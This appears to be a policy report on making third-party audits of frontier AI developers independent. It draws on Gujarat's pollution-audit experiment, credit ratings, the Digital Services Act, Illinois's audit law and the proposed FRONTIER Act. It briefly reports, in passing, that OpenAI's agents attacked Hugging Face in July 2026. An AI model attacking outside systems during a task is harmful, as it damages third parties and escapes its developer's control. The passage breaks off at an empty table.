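In 1996 Gujarat began requiring its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and reported to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

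But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. So many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for some plants. Of the 473 plants in their sample, they randomly put 233 under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

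- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

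The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old rules to find out how inaccurate the existing audits were. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of readings were over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%.

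About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was not statistically significant.

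The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator rarely shut a plant for a small breach. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time.

The trial can't show which of the four parts caused the results, because the researchers introduced them as a package. But it's unlikely that the new rules simply attracted better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new ones.

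The evidence for two of the parts, pay for accuracy and re-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began, but the researchers had not randomised that change. Auditors were also more accurate at plants under the old rules when a college had recently re-checked one of their clients.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody re-checked the readings. Re-checks would achieve less if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do the job properly if the fee doesn't cover the measurements.

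Gujarat adopted part of the package statewide in 2015. The new guidelines required random assignment and double-checking, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong. Software now picks the auditor, so that officials can't influence the choice either, and plants pay a fixed price, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A plant that pays a fixed price for an auditor it didn't choose has little power over the report. But the trial tested the full package, so it doesn't show whether this version works as well.

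### From 473 plants to six developers

AI developers who hire their own evaluators have the same reason as Gujarat's plants to prefer lenient ones, so similar reforms would probably help. Nobody knows how common false or softened reports are in AI, however, so there is no basis for expecting them to fall by 80%.

Random assignment is harder with so few organisations. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. If only three evaluators were qualified for a particular AI test, each could expect to test the same developer about one year in three, and the developer would know this too. The main benefit of random assignment would remain, because the developer still couldn't dismiss an evaluator for an unfavourable report. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, which would suit frontier AI.

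Re-checks could be easier for some AI tests than for pollution, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day, whereas a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test. But a second team can't check whether a developer's safety framework is adequate in the way that Gujarat's colleges checked the auditors' readings, by measuring the same pollutants with the same methods. If evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with the second team, they would have a reason to guess its opinion rather than give their own.

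Auditors in a concentrated market may care more about their reputations, which would make the problem smaller in AI than in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues accept the point about reputation, but add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without regulation. Gujarat's regulator could also enforce its rules by cutting off a plant's electricity. An honest report on a frontier model will change much less if nobody can act on it.

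### Garages, factories and bonds

Studies of inspectors in other fields help separate the effect of who chooses the inspector from the effect of who pays. These studies are not experiments, so other differences could explain some of their findings.

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions for a fixed price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests. A garage's pass rate was slightly higher for each additional garage within 0.2 miles, equivalent to passing about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Garages that tested only one organisation's fleet, and so had no customers to lose, were no more lenient when more garages were nearby. The effect also appeared mainly in cars from before the 2001 model year, whose test was easier to manipulate.

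Fixing the price didn't stop garages from competing on leniency, because drivers could still choose where to go. New garages responded most strongly to competition. Governments that want more AI evaluators to enter the market face a similar risk, since new firms with few clients may be the most eager to please. Vague criteria would make this risk worse, because an evaluator can soften a judgement more easily than a score.

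The evidence on payment alone comes from audits of factories that supply multinational companies. Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, found that auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer paid (about 5.9 per audit, compared with 6.5). Auditors also reported 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before.

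Training seems to have mattered at least as much. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses reported about one more violation than one whose best-trained member had taken two. A rule that protects independence by excluding the most skilled evaluators could therefore make audits worse.

Credit ratings are a well-known case of a company paying for a judgement on itself. In 1974 the rating agency Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had already done so. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's had given lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid, but the gap disappeared after it began charging issuers. Standard & Poor's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring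 in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where one would expect a conflict of interest to show.

*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes the critics' view that neither reputation nor the fear of penalties is enough to correct this. But higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong. Companies may share more private information with an agency they pay, and there is evidence that issuer-paid agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after the change. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off, because a developer may be more open with an evaluator it chose.

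Charging investors for credit ratings instead creates a different bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) suggests that raters lean towards the position of the investor who pays them, though less so when a company has sophisticated investors who scrutinise the ratings. Whoever pays for an AI audit will also have preferences about the result.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

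The European Union has tried to make audits of technology companies independent while letting the companies hire the auditors. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an audit every year. The auditor checks how the company handles duties such as assessing the risks its service poses to society.

The Act has three main rules on independence:

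- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards.
- It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The platforms published most of the first reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the audits. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, for example, and KPMG audited TikTok. The consultancy FTI audited X, and a specialist company, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. Several auditors gave platforms a negative overall opinion.

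In 2021 the legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that a small number of rich platforms could capture the few firms able to audit them. Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann argued in 2024 that big audit firms would bring their standardised methods and crowd out more ambitious ways of testing algorithms. Critics of the first audit reports complained that auditors relied on platforms' own interpretations of vague duties, and that some gave no conclusion on matters the European Commission was already investigating.

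The Act's independence rules still allow auditors to have large financial ties to the platforms. EY, for example, also audits the financial accounts of Meta and of Google's parent company. It might soften a platform audit to protect that income, even though its fee for the platform audit doesn't depend on the result. The ten-year limit on keeping the same auditor is also generous. Even Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop auditors from filing false reports, because a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another.

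Even a fully independent auditor can't make up for too narrow a scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools that was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### What candour costs an evaluator

In AI, Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to having the developer pay, including insurers, pools run by a regulator, and industry levies. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. The signatories of the White House accord are instead due to hire their own auditors by then.

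An example with invented figures shows how the alternatives differ. Suppose an evaluator charges $1 million for an audit, spends $800,000 on the work and keeps $200,000 as profit. It finds a serious problem, and can expect four more audits from the same developer if it plays the problem down but only one if it reports it candidly. Candour would therefore cost the evaluator $600,000 in profit from the three lost audits.

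An evaluator that softens a report also risks losing work from other clients. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone exposes the report, which would cost the evaluator $2 million in such work. The expected loss is $200,000, and after subtracting that, the evaluator still gains $400,000 on average by being lenient.

Now suppose a second team repeats one audit in five, chosen at random, and always detects a softened report. The chance of exposure rises to 28% and the expected cost of being lenient to $560,000, which is still slightly less than the auditor gains from it.

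| Arrangement | Profit at risk if candid | Expected cost if lenient | Net gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $600,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Developer chooses and pays, with re-checks | $600,000 | $560,000 | $40,000 |
| Levy pool pays, developer chooses | $600,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Levy pool pays, random assignment | $0 | $200,000 | –$200,000 |
| Levy pool pays, random assignment and re-checks | $0 | $560,000 | –$560,000 |
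| Public budget pays, ministry chooses and wants the truth | $0 | $200,000 | –$200,000 |
| Public budget pays, ministry chooses and wants good news | $600,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Insurer chooses and pays | $0, if the developer can't switch insurers | $200,000 or more | –$200,000 or less |
| Donor pays, developer can withdraw access | $600,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |

Evaluators can favour a client without noticing, even though few would consciously sell a conclusion for $400,000 and many would report the problem anyway. Over time, the evaluators that favour their clients most may win the most work.

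In this example, a levy pool does nothing if the developer still chooses the evaluator. Who chooses the evaluator matters more than how the money reaches them, which fits what happened at the New York garages. A levy can still pay for work a developer would never commission, such as re-checks. It needn't be large, since one $1 million audit a year for each of the accord's six signatories, plus a repeat of one in five, would cost about $7 million a year. The developers shouldn't run the pool, because they could then choose evaluators collectively.

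Evaluators paid with public money face the same political pressures as a government's own testers. Stein and colleagues recommend combining public money with industry fees, which would make evaluators less dependent on either.

Insurers are attractive because they lose money when an evaluator misses a risk, but they care only about the losses they cover. Suppose a flaw creates a 5% chance of a $10 billion disaster, and the policy pays out at most $50 million. The expected damage is $500 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $2.5 million. It might pay for a $1 million audit but refuse a $3 million one that would be far more likely to find the flaw. Developers could also shop around for an insurer that asks fewer questions. Two of the contributors to Brundage and colleagues' proposal work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit from a larger role for insurers.

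For a non-profit funded by donations, the $600,000 represents future grants it might lose if a developer stopped letting it test new models. A legal right of access would help such an evaluator more than a bigger donation would.

### Equity, credits, jobs and secret funding

An evaluator's staff may own shares in a developer, often because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding shares directly in the company under audit. Other team members would only have to disclose theirs, because excluding everyone who holds shares could leave too few experts. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

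Some industries treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. This limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because an evaluator paid equally by the six signatories and by no one else would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. Evaluators could also take on other clients, though the extra work would take up the time of staff who are already scarce.

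Free computing from a developer is easy to overlook because no money changes hands. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, relied on free use of OpenAI's models. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so credits for testing are more like a financial auditor's use of a desk at the client's office, while credits for the evaluator's other research are closer to a gift. Evaluators should report the two separately and count the research credits, valued at market price, as income from the developer.

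The prospect of a job can influence an evaluator as much as fees can. A tester who hopes to join a developer next year, for much higher pay, has a personal reason not to embarrass it. Cooling-off periods reduce this problem. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting people who recently left a developer work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. The lead auditor should personally sign the findings, so that the subcontractor can't run the audit while someone more reputable leads it in name only.

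Failing to disclose a tie can also do damage in itself. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch didn't disclose until that day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved.

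Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted it should have negotiated harder for transparency. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders had no way to check. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The model and the test conditions had both changed, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating.

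Developers can reasonably pay for benchmarks, which are expensive to write and useful to everyone. The problem was that readers of the first announcement couldn't take the funding into account. Conflict-of-interest rules should therefore cover whoever wrote the test as well as whoever ran it.

### Rules in order of priority

Illinois's audit law and several US bills have their own independence clauses. Developers and evaluators could adopt most of the following rules without waiting for a law. The first rules listed either address the largest incentives or cost little.

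1. Someone other than the developer should choose the evaluator, at random where several are qualified. This takes a trusted body to keep the list, and the developer may get an evaluator that needs months to learn its systems.
2. Evaluators should disclose all fees, credits, shares and job negotiations before they start, as well as who paid for the tests they use. This costs little money, but developers would have to give up secret partnerships, and some evaluators would lose work as a result.
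3. The fee should be fixed in advance, high enough to cover the work and independent of the result. The payer will sometimes overpay for an easy audit, and an evaluator may still do as little as it can for the money.
4. A second team should repeat a random sample of the work. Repeating one audit in five adds about 20% to the bill and gives more people access to dangerous or confidential information.
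5. The evaluator should not assess safeguards it helped to build, or sell the developer related services for a year before and after the audit. This excludes some of the people who understand the safeguards best. Apollo, for example, might have to choose between its testing and its software.
6. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the developer and should observe a cooling-off period when they move in either direction. This makes lead auditors harder to recruit.
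7. A levy pool run by an independent body should replace direct payment. This probably needs a law, and developers will lobby whoever runs the pool. It comes this low on the list because it achieves little while developers still choose their evaluators.
8. Evaluators should rotate after several years. Each change throws away hard-won knowledge of the developer, and for some tests there may be nobody to rotate to. If the first rule is in force, rotation adds less, because the developer can't reward a familiar evaluator by hiring it again.

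## Writing the duty into law: audits, licences and registration

Rules on independence cost developers money or reduce their control, so few developers will adopt all of them unless the law requires it. Lawmakers must also decide which companies the law covers, who may act as an evaluator, how often evaluators report and whether anyone can sue them over a bad audit. Illinois enacted the first American law of this kind in July 2026. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would go further and license some evaluators, while a draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would only require them to register.

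### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, now the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, puts its heaviest duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a safety framework and hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they comply with it, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. California and New York passed similar laws in 2025, but neither requires an audit. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it.

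Auditors in Illinois won't need a licence. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* says the law sets standards for their expertise and freedom from financial conflicts of interest. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. A developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later violations. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's sales.

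Legal summaries disagree about whether Illinois will receive full audit reports. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the full reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, while Hunton says those offices receive summarised and redacted reports.

The bill passed the state House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The main objection to the audits came from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, TechNet's representative complained that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could already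 do the work. Legislators later clarified the auditors' qualifications and moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

TechNet's objection is only partly right about this law, because auditors can check much of a developer's compliance from its records. The objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act, under which some evaluators would also judge whether the framework is good enough.

### What happened in New York City

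New York City already requires some employers to have their software audited, but it does not license the auditors. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since 2023, covers employers that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions. Before using the software, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must have the test repeated every year.

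The auditor calculates the percentage of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the percentage for the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool picks 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no pass mark, so the employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the published documents at 391 employers. They found audit summaries for 18 employers and the notices that employers must give applicants for 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement and lets each employer decide whether its tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing has no such tool or is ignoring the law, which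 the researchers call null compliance.

The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the city department in charge had checked 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. When they made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

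Employers also had a reason not to publish their results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, whereas the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Each day counts as a separate violation, so fines can add up, but only if someone enforces the law.

Illinois will probably avoid the worst of this. Its thresholds are figures that officials can check, they cover only a handful of companies, and the state can publish a list of the developers that comply. But each developer still writes the framework that its auditor checks it against. A frank audit report might also cost a developer more in lawsuits after an accident than the $1 million penalty for not having one.

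### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party. Every company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. "Large" developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. "Very large" ones would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private evaluator with a federal licence, to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

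| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over three years, more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who may evaluate | Third party with suitable expertise | Third party that has worked with frontier safety specialists | Licensed IVO |
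| Independence | No financial conflicts of interest | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; fee can't depend on the result | Proof of independence from the AI industry |
| Access | Law includes protocols to protect company secrets | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The same, but security rules must be narrowly tailored |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
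| Reporting | Redacted summary published; report to state officials | Summary and redacted report published within 30 days | Government and developer at the same time; redacted version published within 30 days |
| Liability | No new right for private citizens to sue | No special protection for auditors | IVO almost immune |

The thresholds would cover different companies. A start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion over three years would need an audit under the FRONTIER Act but not in Illinois. A big software company that trained one frontier model on a total AI budget of $300 million would need one in Illinois but not under the Act.

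A developer with rich investors but no revenue would escape the audits under both. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose start-up set out to build advanced AI before selling anything. The Act closes the loophole only for model reports and incident reports, which have no revenue threshold.

### How an IVO would get, use and lose its licence

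H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use and how it would keep them up to date. The plan would also cover how the applicant would recommend corrections and check that developers make them, which subcontractors it would use, and its staff's qualifications.

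The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". No applicant could meet this test if it were read literally, because an evaluator can't ensure anything about a model that someone else controls. The rules would have to set a lower standard.

The bill defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass if the developer had refused to spend $1 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk. An IVO could recommend the safeguard, but the definition would give that recommendation little support. A better test would be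 whether the developer had taken every precaution worth its cost.

The applicant must also prove that it is independent of the AI industry, report where its money comes from, and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. But very large developers would choose their own IVOs, and there are only about five such developers, according to the blog post. An IVO that relied on their fees would hardly be independent of the industry in the ordinary sense. The requirement's effect therefore depends largely on how the under secretary defines independence, including whether free computing counts as income.

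Once hired, the IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least once every six months. It sends each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a finished report before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations. The IVO has seven more days to say whether that is enough.

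If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The clock starts only when the IVO makes that determination, so a nervous evaluator could delay the referral by continuing to investigate. The secretary could then restrict or suspend the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a fresh finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. Defying an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

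The bill is much weaker when the danger is serious but not imminent. A developer must describe its response to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to follow them. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the IVO model and supports the Act, wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if:

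- its plan was materially misleading, or it departed from the plan in a way that seriously weakened its work;
- a change in its circumstances compromised its independence;
- new technology made its methods obsolete;
- it broke its other duties under the Act;
- a model it had verified fell short of the acceptable level, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

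The last ground gives an evaluator a strong reason to report bad news, which could partly offset its wish to keep the client. It may also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make it hard for officials to identify the few that matter.

### Liability for a bad assessment

The bill would protect an IVO from all claims for losses caused by a model's catastrophic risks, provided the IVO held a licence when it assessed that model. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury.

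The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A victim would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. The victim couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to get the case dismissed. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

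The exception doesn't cover damage to property. Suppose an IVO knowingly passed a dangerous model, which then wiped a bank's records and caused $5 billion in losses without injuring anyone. The IVO could lose its licence, but the bank could not sue it.

There is a reasonable case for giving evaluators some legal protection. The bill defines a catastrophe as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An evaluator with $20 million in assets couldn't pay for that and would struggle to find an insurer. Fear of lawsuits might keep careful firms out of the market or push them towards yes-or-no checks. Immunity also removes less deterrence than it seems to, because a firm worth $20 million can't lose more than that.

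But the same immunity would cover a large accounting firm that could afford to pay damages, and it excuses even gross carelessness. A cap on damages would be a better compromise. Germany, for example, limits an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence in auditing a listed company's accounts to €16 million. A cap of several times the fee would give an IVO a financial reason to be careful without letting one mistake bankrupt it.

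The Act's compliance auditors get no such protection. An accounting firm with a licence could therefore be sued for carelessly checking whether a developer followed its framework, but not for carelessly judging that the framework was good enough, which could do far more harm.

### Anthropic's register and the fear of a bottleneck

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the government but would not need a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

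The draft also differs on emergencies. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic has an interest in this rule, since the June export order took two of its models offline for 18 days. A judge would be a useful check on an arbitrary order, and courts can act within days when they have to. But the government would need evidence ready to present, and a model that was attacking computer systems could do a lot of damage before the court ruled.

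The main argument for a register is that licensing could leave developers with very few evaluators to choose from. Something similar happened with credit ratings. From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission decided which agencies' ratings counted under its rules. It had no clear published criteria and let in few newcomers, and by the end of 2000 mergers had left only Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. In 2006 Congress replaced this system with registration under set criteria. About ten agencies are now registered, but the same three still issue roughly 95% of ratings. A slow first round of AI licences could favour the first few IVOs for decades.

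The shortage would also make revocation less credible. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four big accounting firms remained. Three years later, when KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of bringing a case that might have destroyed the firm. By most accounts, they did so partly because they worried about leaving only three. If only two or three IVOs could assess OpenAI or Google, an under secretary would hesitate to close one down.

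The work could easily exceed the supply of auditors. If five developers each had an assessment like Apollo's current one at OpenAI every six months, the work would take 20 person-years annually, equivalent to most of METR's technical staff. A team that stayed in place would need less time for each repeat, but it would also have other risks to examine. Gottheimer treats this shortage as a reason for the government to review models itself.

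Two provisions of the FRONTIER Act seem meant to address this problem. IVOs could hire specialists as subcontractors, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. But subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO, so a specialist that also sold software to AI developers might not qualify as either an IVO or a subcontractor.

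A register would let evaluators start sooner than licensing would, but it would also admit lenient evaluators, and developers could seek them out. Registration need not be lax, though. The board that Congress created after Enron inspects the accounting firms on its register and can bar them. A licence may well protect the public less than that kind of register if nobody inspects the evaluators' work. Congress could combine the two by letting evaluators begin work once they register, then requiring a full licence after inspectors have examined their first audit.

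### How quickly an audit goes out of date

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's "time horizon" is the length at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

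Time horizons double about 3.3 times a year, so they grow about tenfold between annual audits and a little more than threefold in six months. If an evaluator examined a model with a 27-hour horizon today and the trend continued, the leading model six months later would manage tasks of about 86 hours, or two working weeks. After a year, the leading model would manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

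The audit itself also takes time. If an evaluator works for four months and the developer publishes the report a month later, horizons will have grown by a factor of about 2.6 since the work began.

Annual audits can still be useful. A finding that managers skipped a required safety review in March is still true in December and may matter just as much, but a finding that the safeguards are adequate can go out of date with the next model. The FRONTIER Act's timetable roughly reflects this difference, with compliance audits once a year and adequacy assessments at least twice a year.

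Even six months is too long if something changes suddenly. If an IVO concludes that its earlier assessment no longer holds, for example because a model has developed a new ability, the Act requires it to say so within seven days. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a major change to a model. With that power, the government could have demanded an assessment at once in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, instead of relying on OpenAI to invite METR. Illinois requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but audits happen only once a year.

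Other laws should copy these triggers. A yearly audit can check how the company is run, while a new model, a big jump in test scores or a serious incident should each prompt a fresh review of whether the safeguards are adequate.

The FRONTIER Act would be slow to start, however. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first IVO able to take on a client got its licence. If the Act became law in July 2027, the rules took the full 180 days and the first licence took six months more, that duty would begin in mid-2029. The first report might not arrive until the end of that year. If METR's trend lasted until then, which is far from certain, time horizons would have grown about 300-fold since the Act became law.

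### Where the bills stand after the elections

Illinois's law is the only one of the three designs that will soon be in force. Its first provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Instead, Trahan outlined a new version on 19 November. Lau and colleagues report that it would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the new version would also let officials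 order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which would meet Fathom's main criticism. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

The sponsors disagree most visibly about state laws. Their first attempt, a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, also included licensed evaluators and would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

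The sponsors narrowed that restriction over the next seven weeks and won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, backed the FRONTIER Act. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for improvements.

But as introduced, the bill would still bar states from imposing new duties on developers in third-party auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. Congress could therefore have abolished Illinois's audits before the first one took place. The November version would preserve state laws that protect the public better than the federal law does.

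Developers would prefer one set of rules. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that then become the national standard. Anthropic supported the Illinois law, yet its own draft would override some state laws. The company has since called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also wants a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the group was not among the organisations Trahan's office quoted in support of the bill.

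In January Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. If Trump vetoed one, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate with everyone present, so about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats.

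Trahan's version will also compete with a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure that Ted Lieu is drafting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who becomes one of the House Democrats' leaders in January, also wants states to be free to set stricter rules, so Illinois's audits look likely to survive if either Democrat's bill becomes law.

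## Agreeing access and publication, then checking what was done

Until an audit law takes effect, American developers and their evaluators settle most matters by contract. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually write a new contract for each engagement and that outsiders rarely see the terms. METR has been unusually open about its dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so its engagements show what an evaluator can obtain and what it gives up in return.

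The parties have eight points to settle, roughly in this order:

| Point | Weak term | Strong term | What the developer may fairly protect |
|---|---|---|---|
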